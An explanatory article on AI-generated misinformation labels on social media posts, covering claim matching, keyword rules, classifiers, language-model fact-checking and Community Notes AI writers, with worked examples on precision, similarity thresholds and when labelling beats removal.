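# AI-generated labels on misleading posts as an alternative to removal

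## What is an AI-generated misinformation label?

A misinformation label is a notice on a social media post that warns the post may be false or misleading, or supplies context the post leaves out. The label is AI-generated when software picks the post, writes the wording, or both. Platforms such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) attach these labels mainly to posts they have decided to leave online, often as an alternative to deletion.

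Posts on Facebook falsely claimed that people could save someone having a stroke by pricking the person's finger with a needle and drawing blood. After a fact-checker in France debunked the claim, Facebook's software found over 20 web domains and over 1,400 links spreading it, according to *Increasing Our Efforts to Fight False News* (Lyons, 2018), a company announcement.

A platform can delete a misleading post, rank it lower in feeds so fewer people see it, cover it with a warning that readers have to click through, or leave it in plain view with a label attached. Twitter announced click-through warnings for potentially harmful coronavirus tweets in May 2020, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that readers could either open a page of third-party expert discussion or go on to the tweet. By default, the platform does nothing, and Lyons put the volume on Facebook at more than a billion pieces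 of content a day, far too many for fact-checkers to review one by one.

### Hard and soft moderation

Researchers divide platforms' responses to misleading posts into hard and soft moderation. Hard moderation means removing a post or suspending an account. Soft moderation leaves the post available but attaches information to it, adds friction (such as a cover that takes an extra click to open) or reduces its reach. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than two hundred papers and fourteen platforms' rules, draws roughly the same line. It defines soft moderation broadly, though, and includes a 12-hour lockout for an account with two or three strikes because the ban is temporary.

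Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, uses the term more narrowly, for warning labels on posts that stay accessible, which excludes reducing a post's reach. There is a case for keeping the two separate, because readers can only disagree with moderation they notice. Karami (2025), in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*, rates labels as highly perceptible and reduced reach as hardly perceptible.

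Facebook has used a strategy called "remove, reduce, inform" since 2016 (Rosen and Lyons, 2019, *Remove, Reduce, Inform*). It removes content that breaks its Community Standards. It reduces the spread of content that it considers a problem but that breaks no rule, such as clickbait and most misinformation. It informs people by adding context, so that they can choose what to click, read or share. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still used these three headings in *Taking action*, its summary of how it enforces its rules.

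Some misinformation falls under "remove". According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, updated in April 2025, the company deletes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, or that could interfere with voting. Someone who tries the needle in the stroke post before calling for help loses time, but a moderator could argue either way about whether that harm is direct and imminent. In 2018 Facebook presented its handling of the claim as a success for fact-checking and matching, and did not mention deletion.

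Platforms often reduce a post's reach when they label it. Under the rules in Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company adds a notice to posts that fact-checkers rate False or Altered and dramatically reduces their distribution. It reduces distribution less for posts rated Partly false, and mostly just adds information to those rated Missing context. Lyons put the average reduction at 80% for stories rated false. Similarly, Karami recounts that in 2020 Twitter put warnings on some election tweets and also disabled likes and plain retweets. So when a platform reports that labelled posts spread less, part of the effect may come from the demotion.

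### Three jobs, four arrangements

Making a label involves choosing the post, judging its claim, and writing the text that readers see. People call a label "AI-generated" when software does any of this work, so the term covers some very different systems, with four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Choosing the post | Judging the claim | Writing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched fact-check | Software finds the copies | Fact-checker | Fact-checker, plus a stock notice |
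| Keyword or topic rule | Software, by a fixed rule | People, once for the whole topic | People, in advance |
| Classifier | Software | People, sometimes after a prediction by software | People |
| AI note writer | Software, largely from posts that users query | Software first, then human raters | Software |

Meta uses matching outside the United States. A fact-checker rates one post, and software then finds identical or nearly identical posts and puts the notice on those too, without checking whether they are true. Meta generally does not extend the notice to similar claims in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false statement true. A copied image of the stroke advice would therefore get the notice, but a reworded version probably would not.

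The standard example of a keyword rule is a label Twitter used in June 2020. The label, "Get the facts about COVID-19", linked to a page debunking the rumour that 5G mobile networks cause the coronavirus. Users noticed it on tweets unrelated to the rumour and worked out what seemed to trigger it. Digital Trends reported that the trigger was the words "frequency" and "oxygen". Gizmodo (2020) also listed "5G", though a joke it reproduced about running short of oxygen while scuba diving contained only the other two words. Twitter apologised. People had judged the 5G rumour, and the rule applied their judgment to any tweet containing the words, without anyone at the company having to assess that tweet. Singhal and colleagues note the same weakness in keyword methods for detecting hate speech, which produce many false alarms mostly because they ignore context.

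A classifier is a model that learns from examples how to sort posts, so it does not depend on a fixed list of words. Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) built a system of this general type, Lambretta, which ranks tweets as candidates for soft moderation. They used it to find tweets discussing false claims about the 2020 US election that others had already debunked, and it flagged over 20 times more tweets than Twitter had.

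Meta's software predicts which posts are misinformation, using signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show those posts lower in people's feeds before any fact-checker has looked at them, a change users are less likely to notice than a label. It adds the label only after a person has rated the post.

The newest arrangement is used by Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers propose short, sourced corrections and rate one another's proposals. A scoring rule called the bridging algorithm publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The note then has "helpful status" and is visible to everyone under the post. Since September 2025, X has also accepted proposals from AI note writers, which are automated accounts that work through a public software interface.

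Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these AI writers, which they run at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. The writer takes posts from feeds built around users' requests, researches them with versions of the Grok language model, drafts several notes and discards the weak ones. It may also decide that a post needs no note. Between 2 and 29 June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status. Software does all three jobs, but only provisionally, because a note reaches the general public only if raters approve it. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which overlaps with whether it is accurate but is not the same.

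### A short timeline

Facebook's original label used little automation. Mosseri (2016) explained in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* that user reports and "other signals" would send stories to outside fact-checkers, whose verdict determined whether a story was labeled. The label, archived by Montgomery Polny and Wihbey (2021) in *The Evolution of Social Media Content Labeling*, was a banner under the link preview with a red exclamation icon.

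- December 2016: Facebook announces its "disputed" flags.
- December 2017: Facebook replaces the flags with Related Articles, which led to fewer shares of false stories, according to Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*.
- June 2018: Facebook reports matching one fact-check to over 1,400 links.
- May 2020: Twitter announces labels and covers for coronavirus tweets.
- January 2021: Twitter starts Community Notes as a pilot.
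- April 2025: Meta states that it no longer shows fact-check labels in the United States, where it is introducing Community Notes.
- September 2025: X admits the first AI note writer.
- June 2026: One AI writer produces 52% of notes with helpful status, by Miller and colleagues' count.

### Labels made by AI and labels about AI

Platforms also attach AI-origin labels, which tell readers that someone used AI to make a picture, video or text but don't indicate whether a post's claim is true. Meta, for example, requires one on a realistic AI-made video of people walking around an outdoor market, even though such a video need not mislead anyone about anything important. A post can also mislead without using AI. Lyons's 2018 announcement mentions photographs from an earlier tragedy that people pass off as scenes from a current conflict. Because the photograph is genuine but the post's claim is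 false, the post calls for a misinformation label rather than an AI-origin label.

When an AI writer proposes a Community Note, the note is a misinformation label that also carries an AI-origin label. The AI-origin label is purple text on the rating form and on the note's detail page that identifies the note as AI-generated.

The two are easy to confuse because software often places AI-origin labels too, and makes mistakes with them. In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on images whose files carried certain industry tags, even if a photographer had made only a small adjustment. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that after photographers protested, Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" in July without changing which images received it.

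Rules of this kind are spreading quickly. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-made content. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X is testing automatic tags that would show whether and how a user applied AI, and why the system flagged the post. The explanation is partly meant to help creators contest a wrong tag.

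Facebook went further in December, when it stopped recommending realistic AI-made content that the creator had not declared (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Creators can recover their reach by adding the label or asking for a review. The penalty is for failing to disclose, so it can apply to an entirely accurate video.

### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a labelling system works. Suppose software checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 are misleading enough to deserve a label. The counts below are invented.

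| | Deserve a label | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Not labelled | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of labelled posts that deserve the label (160 out of 258, or 62%). Recall is the share of posts deserving a label that receive one (160 out of 200, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of sound posts that the software labels (98 out of 9,800, or 1%).

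Although the software wrongly labels only 1% of accurate posts, its precision is 62%, which means nearly four labels in ten are wrong. This happens because there are so many more accurate posts than misleading ones. Precision falls further when misinformation is rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 posts deserved a label, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the software would label 16 posts correctly and about 100 wrongly, for a precision of roughly 14%. If a company publishes only its false positive rate, users therefore learn very little about whether to trust a given label.

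All three measures also depend on somebody deciding which posts deserve a label. For labels based on matched fact-checks, the natural standard is the fact-checker's rating, so a fact-checker's mistake isn't counted as an error, no matter how many posts are labeled because of it. Recall is also difficult to measure because researchers have to search through the posts that received no label. The Lambretta result suggests that Twitter's recall on election claims was low, provided that most of the extra tweets deserved a warning.

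## How does software decide which posts to label?

Platforms select posts to label using claim matching, keyword rules, classifiers and language models, often in combination. With any of these methods, someone must decide how strong the evidence has to be before a label appears.

### Claim matching

In claim matching, a platform keeps a database of posts that fact-checkers have rated, and software copies the label to any new post that is similar enough to one of them. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) reported that in April 2020 the company put warnings on about 50 million pieces of content about COVID-19, based on around 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, or roughly 6,700 warnings per article.

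To compare texts, the software runs each one through an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). Developers train the model so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

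The software then looks for the stored claims closest to the new post. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) describes a common two-stage method. A fast model picks a shortlist of fact-checks (50 in the paper's tests), and a slower model, called a reranker, ranks them.

Finally, the software applies a threshold. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) links two posts whenever their cosine similarity exceeds a set value, and treats every connected group as one claim. A post can join a group by resembling a single member, so after a long chain of small rewordings, a group may include posts that differ noticeably from the original.

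Suppose a fact-checker has rated this sentence false: "Pricking a stroke victim's finger with a needle until it bleeds can save their life." Three people then post about it. The similarity scores are invented.

| Post | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: the same sentence with two exclamation marks | 0.98 | Label | Label | Label |
| Rebuttal: the same sentence in quotation marks, then "No it can't. Call an ambulance." | 0.87 | None | Label | Label |
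| Paraphrase: "If grandad's face droops, jab his fingertip and squeeze out some drops. It could keep him alive." | 0.74 | None | None | Label |

A threshold of 0.90 catches the copy. This is a realistic setting for copies, since *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), which studied near-identical misinformation tweets in India, found an average similarity of 0.99 within groups and a minimum of 0.91. At 0.80 the software also labels the rebuttal, the only post that gives good medical advice. It labels the paraphrase only at 0.70. No threshold labels both false posts without also labeling the rebuttal, because the rebuttal contains the whole false sentence and the score doesn't measure whether the writer agrees with it.

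Magomere and colleagues tested how well matching works when claims are negated or otherwise edited, by having GPT-4o rewrite claims as users do. They wanted a negated claim to lead back to the same fact-check, since the same article settles both versions. Some common embedding models did this very well, ranking the right fact-check slightly higher after the negation than before. That helps a fact-checker searching an archive, but a platform that copies labels automatically would put a warning on a post that rebuts the false claim.

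Smaller changes can also make a false claim harder to detect. Typos lowered the ranking score of all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model used in *Language Mutations*, from 0.76 to 0.68, and rewriting claims in Nigerian Pidgin lowered it from 0.74 to 0.65. Scores barely fell for larger embedding models built from language models, but these models need more storage and run more slowly, which matters to a company checking every post.

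Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes software that predicts when two posts make the same claim in different words, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". It does this partly by using an embedding that covers many languages, and then flags the new version to fact-checkers. In the stroke example, the platform could automatically label posts that score above 0.90 and send those between 0.70 and 0.90 to a fact-checker, who would label the paraphrase and leave the rebuttal alone. This review would take up the fact-checker's time.

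### Matching pictures

Image matching follows the same steps. In May 2020, Facebook was using SimSearchNet, a neural network built to detect near-exact duplicates, on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram. Its successor, SimSearchNet++, is better at matching images that have been cropped, blurred or screenshotted. Heavily edited images are still hard to match, and Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* reports that the most common way to evade detection was to paste part of one photo onto another.

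A matcher can also match too many images. Facebook's 2020 post on COVID-19 shows two copies of a false graphic and a third image that looks almost the same but has a harmless banner and must not be labeled. For images with text, SimSearchNet++ therefore adds optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the words in the picture. Facebook described its precision as very high but gave no figure.

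Researchers publish more detail about how their systems work. In *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) started from images that Twitter had labelled around the 2020 US election. Their software converts each image to a perceptual hash, a string of 256 bits that changes little when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. If two images' hashes differ by 90 bits or fewer, the software treats them as a possible match. It then reads the text in both images and keeps the match only if the words overlap somewhat. For one test image with the word "Fraud" across it, a search by appearance alone also returned a picture of Fox News projecting a win for Joe Biden.

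OCR reads only the text inside a picture, but the false claim is often in the caption. The researchers examined 4,267 images from tweets that Twitter had labelled and kept only 959 as relevant to false election claims. The rest included images such as a cartoon frog attached to a tweet about fraud. If a platform copied labels to every post with the same picture, it would label posts just for containing the frog.

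Some misleading posts pair a genuine photograph with a false caption. Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) explained that software would have to identify where a war photo came from, what the new caption implies, and whether the two conflict, and that this still required human review. X partly solves the problem by letting Community Notes contributors mark a note as being about the image, so that it also appears on other posts with the same image. This works if the note is true of the image whatever the caption says. A note explaining that a photo comes from an earlier war would be useful under a false caption but redundant under an accurate one.

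In a video, the claim may only be spoken. Facebook's approach in 2018 was to transcribe the audio, look for a match among debunked claims, and have fact-checkers confirm it. The company said then that it was further along with reading text in photos than with transcribing audio.

Matching works only if someone has already checked the claim. Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues, who built Lambretta, cite research finding that fact-checks trail false stories by 10 to 20 hours, so matching tends to miss a rumour's first day. Matching also depends on fact-checkers continuing to work. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported in September that Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for its fact-checking programme. If Meta does end the programme there, its matching software will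 need another source of verdicts.

### Keyword and topic rules

A keyword rule doesn't need a fact-check of each claim, so it can cover a rumour that is ten minutes old. But the label gives readers little information about the post. *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022) found warnings on more than 97% of the TikTok videos under certain hashtags, including #coronavirus and #covidvaccine, so viewers would learn from a warning only that the video was about the pandemic.

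Broad rules can also miss posts they are meant to cover. Facebook promised to direct users to its Voting Information Center when they discussed voting, but Columbia Journalism Review found that Facebook failed to do so for about 90% of the posts in the Review's dataset.

Lambretta looks for tweets about a specific claim rather than a whole topic. It splits tweets that moderators have already labelled into statements, scores each statement from 0 to 1 for whether it makes a checkable assertion, and keeps those above 0.49. "And that, ladies and gentlemen, is how you steal an election" scored 0.285, while a sentence with figures on votes cast and proven fraud cases scored 0.85. For each remaining statement, a model chooses the combination of words that best finds other tweets about the same claim. For a story about dead people voting in Michigan, the words were "michigan", "dead" and "ballot".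 Any one of them alone would bring in a huge number of irrelevant tweets.

The approach still can't distinguish tweets that spread a claim from tweets that dispute it or joke about it. The researchers read 1,500 of the tweets that Lambretta had flagged. They counted only the 59 unrelated to the claim as false positives, but another 122 disputed the claim and 15 were satire. Their count is reasonable for software that suggests tweets to human moderators, as Lambretta's designers intended. If a platform put warnings on all 1,500 automatically, as many as 13% of the warnings would be on tweets that were irrelevant, satirical or correct.

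Determined users can avoid listed words by using synonyms or coded phrases. Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues argue that this would backfire because the general public would have to learn the code. That seems right for claims meant to reach strangers, but less so for claims shared within a group that already knows the code.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier gives each new post a score for how much it resembles the misleading posts in its training data. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, drew on surveys of the field to list five kinds of evidence that such systems use:

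- knowledge: how the content compares with existing facts or fact-checks
- source: who wrote the post and who is spreading it
- propagation: how fast and how widely it travels
- stance: what other users say or signal in response
- style: its tone and wording

In 2018, Facebook's system considered user reports, comments expressing disbelief, and whether the Pages sharing a post had a record of posting things that fact-checkers had rated false.

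All of this evidence except knowledge is circumstantial. A Page with a bad record sometimes posts something true, and accurate but surprising news attracts disbelieving comments. Satire may deliberately copy the style of a hoax. Propagation is useful only after a post has started to spread, which is late for a label meant to reach the first readers.

Singhal and colleagues note that a classifier's performance can also drop significantly on examples unlike its training data, so one trained on election rumours may do badly with rumours about a new disease.

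Labels written by a classifier can also be less informative, because the classifier produces only a score and perhaps the reason behind it, whereas a matched post comes with an article that explains the error. Lim and Perrault wrote labels of this kind for an experiment, including one telling readers that many other posts by the same account had been reported as false. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't let readers check the claim in the post. Classifiers are better suited to choosing what a fact-checker should look at next, which is how Facebook described using its own.

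### Fact-checking with a language model

A language model that can search the web could label posts without waiting for a fact-checker. It has to find the checkable claim in a post, retrieve sources, compare them with the claim, reach a verdict or decline to give one, and write the label. An error at any step usually carries through to the end.

To find a post's claim, a model has to interpret what the author means. If it takes a joke literally, it may find good sources that contradict the joke. Many posts also imply their claim, for instance by putting a real statistic next to an unrelated photograph. For video, the model needs the speech and the relevant frames as well as the caption.

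Retrieval seems to matter most, judging by *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 15 models to rate thousands of claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the results across all six, with 1 as a perfect score. Standard models without outside information scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, the best model scored 0.90.

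The models date from early 2025 or before, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The high scores also need careful reading, because the database held the article about each claim being tested, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict, which is claim matching with a language model as the last step. No such summary exists for a claim that nobody has checked, so the web search result is a better guide to how models would handle those claims.

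Paudel, Ling and colleagues found that commercial image search services did poorly on pictures from Twitter and Facebook because those platforms restrict automated visitors. A model may therefore be unable to trace a picture to the post where it first appeared. A tool with access to the platform's own search has an advantage. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a system on X that searches both the web and X itself.

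Another way to improve retrieval is to check a collection of debunked claims before the open web. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that does this for its users. One of its two search services compares only the first 100 characters of a text with the database, to avoid distant matches. It shows results scoring above 40, with a link to the original debunk. The other service compares more of the text. A post that opens with a personal story of 100 characters or more would probably need the second service.

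Comparing the claim with the evidence then depends on details such as dates and places. An article may show that a bridge was open last week without settling whether it is open today. The model also needs a way to withhold a verdict. DeVerna and colleagues added a "Not Enough Information" option to PolitiFact's scale so that models did not have to give a rating, and Li and Bakker's system tests whether it has enough evidence before it writes a note. Without such a step, a system will produce a verdict even on an hour-old rumour, whatever evidence it finds.

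Writing a label's text is probably the easiest part when the source is good. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5, already an old model, summarise the PolitiFact articles, and two people compared 100 of the summaries with the originals. One rated all 100 faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three.

Results from live use are consistent with this. Li and Bakker found that raters on X preferred their system's notes to human ones, by a wider margin on text-only posts than on posts with images or videos. The system did well on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that it works best where authoritative sources already exist. Because the raters judged helpfulness, these results are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

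### Where to set the threshold

Each method produces a score, and a threshold determines which posts get a label. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Paudel, Ling and colleagues measured this for image matching by searching for lookalikes of 50 election-related pictures and checking the results by hand, which left 9,785 genuine matches. The hash method was PDQHash, which PIXELMOD uses.

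| Rule for a match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 bits differ | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| Up to 40 bits differ | 97.5% | 83.8% |
| Up to 90 bits differ, and the text overlaps | 99.0% | 97.9% |

Going from 32 bits to 40 lowers overall precision by less than two points, but more than a quarter of the extra matches are errors. At 32 bits the software finds about 7,810 of the genuine matches and makes about 60 wrong ones. At 40 bits it finds about 8,200 and makes about 210 wrong ones. The looser rule therefore adds roughly 390 correct matches and 150 wrong ones.

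The method in the third row largely avoids the trade-off by also reading the text, which removes most of the bad matches that a loose visual threshold lets in. The recall figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same kinds of hash to find the genuine matches and so didn't count copies too altered for any of those hashes to detect.

The right threshold for labelling depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong label does harm *W* and a missed one does harm *M*, a platform should label a post when the probability *p* that it deserves a label is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). A platform that considers a wrong label four times as bad as a missed one should label only when *p* is above 0.8. Sending a post to a fact-checker does much less harm than wrongly labelling it, so the threshold for review can be far lower. X leans towards caution when it copies notes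 between images. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* quotes the Community Notes team as intending to "err on the side of precision".

The formula needs a probability, and a similarity score isn't one. In the stroke example, the rebuttal scored 0.87 but had no chance of deserving the label. To estimate how likely a post with a given score is to deserve the label, a platform needs people to check a sample of posts at each score level, and to repeat the check when the topic changes. A threshold that gave good precision in the last week of an election campaign may give poor precision a month later, when far fewer of the posts it picks up are false.

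## Why label a post instead of removing it?

A platform that has estimated how likely a post is to be misleading still has to choose what to do about it. In May 2019 a supporter of President Trump slowed down a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she appeared drunk. Goldman (2021) recounts in *Content Moderation Remedies* that YouTube removed the video, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up but told people who were about to share it that fact-checkers and news organisations had reported on it.

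Critics attacked Facebook for leaving the video up. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the choice deserves more attention, because lawmakers and platforms have mostly treated removal as the only remedy for a post that breaks the rules.

### The argument for labelling

The argument has four premises:

1. Platforms are often unsure whether a post is misleading.
2. When a platform is wrong, removing the post harms its author and audience more than labelling it would.
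3. A wrong label is easier to correct than a wrong removal.
4. Labelling answers speech with more speech, so people can still read the post and argue with it.

If all four are true, a platform with real doubts about a post should usually label it rather than delete it.

Moderators can recognise some forbidden material just by looking at it. Goldman's example is images of child sexual abuse, which he thinks platforms should always remove as quickly as possible. Misinformation is more like defamation. To identify defamation, a platform would have to know whether a statement about someone is true, and it usually doesn't have the information. Goldman points out that a platform that waited for proof would have to pay for an investigation, and would do nothing where proof was impossible.

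When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author may lose more than the post. On most platforms, a removal also puts a strike on the account, which can lead to suspension, according to Jeff Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, in *Remove or Reduce?*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. The audience loses whatever the post would have told them. *COVID-19 Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* (Buzzell, 2020) mentions several days in March 2020 when Facebook's moderation software removed a substantial amount of legitimate material about the pandemic. If the software had labelled those posts instead, people would have seen some misplaced warnings but could still have read the posts.

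A platform can undo a mistaken label more fully than a mistaken removal, because the labelled post stayed available while people were discussing the subject. Even so, people who saw the label may never learn that the platform withdrew it. Goldman compares the choice to a court's injunctions. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, before anyone has proved the case, but usually waits for proof before issuing a permanent one. Similarly, a platform can use a mild measure while facts are still coming in.

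Labels also keep the discussion open. Goldman notes that if a post stays up, other users can correct it in the comments. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler, in *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media*, defend labels partly because users can see them. Readers can't tell when a platform demotes a post, and when it deletes one, they can't see what it deleted. They also think that suppressing a conspiracy theory may strengthen its believers' convictions or send them to a platform with less moderation, so a strong label linking to good sources might work better. A gift from Facebook, which benefits from arguments for leaving posts up, helped fund their work.

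### Proportionality

Lawyers reach a similar conclusion from human rights law. Its principle of proportionality requires anyone who restricts speech to use the least restrictive means that achieves the aim. Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) argues that platforms should therefore consider the whole range of options between leaving a post up and taking it down, and describes adding context as more proportionate than removal. *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, uses the Board's cases to show how platforms can apply the principle. Human rights law also requires a legitimate aim and legality, which Howard explains as clear rules that people can know in advance.

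On UCL Uncovering Politics, Howard applied the test to posts denying that people cause climate change. He took the aim to be a rational public debate, and argued that demoting false posts is enough to stop them from taking over the discussion, so platforms don't need to delete them all.

His argument doesn't transfer completely to labels, which he treats as a separate measure. Demotion reduces the number of people who see false posts, but a label on its own doesn't, so it helps only if it changes how people respond. Howard's test also requires that a restriction have some chance of achieving its aim, so a label is the least restrictive means only if it works.

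### How sure does a platform need to be?

The argument depends on the probability that a post is misleading, so it helps to work out how high that probability has to be for each measure. Call the probability *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of using a measure on a misleading post and *C* the cost of using it on a sound one, both compared with leaving the post alone. On average, using the measure gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth using when

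*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

This is the previous section's rule for setting a labelling threshold, where *C* is the harm of a wrong label and *B* is the harm of a missed one. It applies equally well to removal.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic medical formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. This equals *H* / (*H* + *B*), the same rule with a different letter.

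Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing a misleading post does 10 units of good and removing a sound one does 40 units of harm. Labelling has smaller effects, doing 4 units of good on a misleading post and 2 units of harm on a sound one.

- Removal beats doing nothing when *p* is above 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
- Labelling beats doing nothing when *p* is above 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33.

A platform that can do either also has to compare them. Removal is better than labelling when

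10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 44*p* > 38, or *p* above 0.86. Another way to get this is to treat the step from a label to a removal as a measure in itself. It adds 6 units of benefit if the post is misleading and 38 units of harm if it isn't, so its threshold is 38 / (38 + 6).

| Probability that the post is misleading | Average result of removing | Average result of labelling | Best choice |
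|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −30.0 | −0.8 | Leave it alone |
| 0.50 | −15.0 | +1.0 | Label |
| 0.82 | +1.0 | +2.9 | Label |
| 0.95 | +7.5 | +3.7 | Remove |

Labelling is the best option between 0.33 and 0.86. At 0.82, for example, removing the post is better than doing nothing, but labelling is better still. Having labels available should therefore make a platform a little more reluctant to delete posts.

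The choice between removing and labeling posts can matter a lot, even when the software makes the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the software picked out 258 posts and was right about 160 of them. If the platform deletes all 258, it gains 1,600 units from the misleading posts and loses 3,920 from the other 98, a net loss of 2,320. If it labels them, it gains 640 and loses 196, a net gain of 444.

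Goldman suggests rating the severity of violations from 0 to 100, with automatic removal above some cut-off and milder remedies below it, and treats confidence as a separate factor. The formula combines severity and confidence, since *B* is larger for more severe violations and *p* is higher for more certain ones.

However, a platform has to measure the probability that a post is misleading separately from the harm it could do. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula goes wrong when the harm is part of the definition of the disease, because the harm then counts twice. Platforms could easily make the same mistake. Software trained to recognise "harmful misinformation" may already give posts on dangerous topics a higher score, so the platform shouldn't also lower the threshold for those topics.

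The size of the middle range also depends on what a label involves. Outside the United States, Meta both labels and demotes posts that fact-checkers rate false. If the two measures together do 6 units of good on a misleading post and 10 units of harm on a sound one, they are worth using only when the probability that the post is misleading is above 0.63, and removal becomes the better choice above 0.88. Howard accepted on the podcast that the more aggressive a demotion is, the closer it comes to removal. A platform that heavily demotes every labelled post should therefore be nearly as sure before labelling as before deleting.

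### Does the lower threshold spread intervention too widely?

A threshold of 0.33 brings many more posts under moderation than one of 0.80. Suppose 50 posts on a platform each have a 0.9 probability of being misleading, and 400 each have a 0.4 probability. If the platform can only remove posts, it removes the 50 and is wrong about 5. If it can also label posts, it labels the 400 as well, 240 of which are not misleading. It then makes 245 mistakes instead of 5, although a mistaken label usually harms the author far less than a mistaken removal.

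With the numbers above, the 400 labels still produce a net gain of 160 units. But this assumes that a label's benefit stays the same however many labels there are. If three out of five labels are wrong, readers may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. If the benefit of a correct label drops from 4 to below 3, the 400 labels do more harm than good. The formula applies to one post at a time, so it leaves out this effect unless the platform includes it in the costs.

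More options also make moderation slower and less consistent. In Goldman's hypothetical example, a moderator who spends a minute on each post needs another ten seconds to choose from a menu of remedies. The extra time raises the workload by more than 15%, and the choice creates more opportunities to treat similar posts differently.

Some people also report posts in bad faith to get them removed. Goldman thinks milder remedies help, because a false report is then less likely to lead to removal. The lower threshold for labeling partly offsets this benefit, since it would be easier to get a rival's post labeled than deleted.

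A platform can match a label's wording to the strength of the evidence. Goldman suggests using warnings and fact-checks to signal that the platform is uncertain. A notice that a claim is disputed does little harm if the claim turns out to be true, so it needs less evidence than a notice calling the claim false.

A platform can also set a stricter threshold than the formula gives, which Howard would probably prefer. The podcast's host, Emily McTernan, asked him about the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which some people say platforms wrongly treated as misinformation. He answered that platforms need very high confidence to act on misinformation, for example because nearly all qualified experts agree, and should be ready to revise their decisions. He was mainly discussing demotion, but a "false" label also takes a side in a dispute.

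### What about dangerous falsehoods?

A label leaves the false claim where people can read it. That is a serious weakness if acting on the claim could kill someone, as with the advice to prick a stroke victim's finger. Suppose removing such a post does 400 units of good rather than 10, and a label still does 40% as much, or 160 units. If the harm from mistakes stays the same, removal beats doing nothing when the probability that the post is misleading is above 0.09, and beats labelling when it is above 0.14. The range where labelling is the best choice almost disappears, even though the label does far more good than before.

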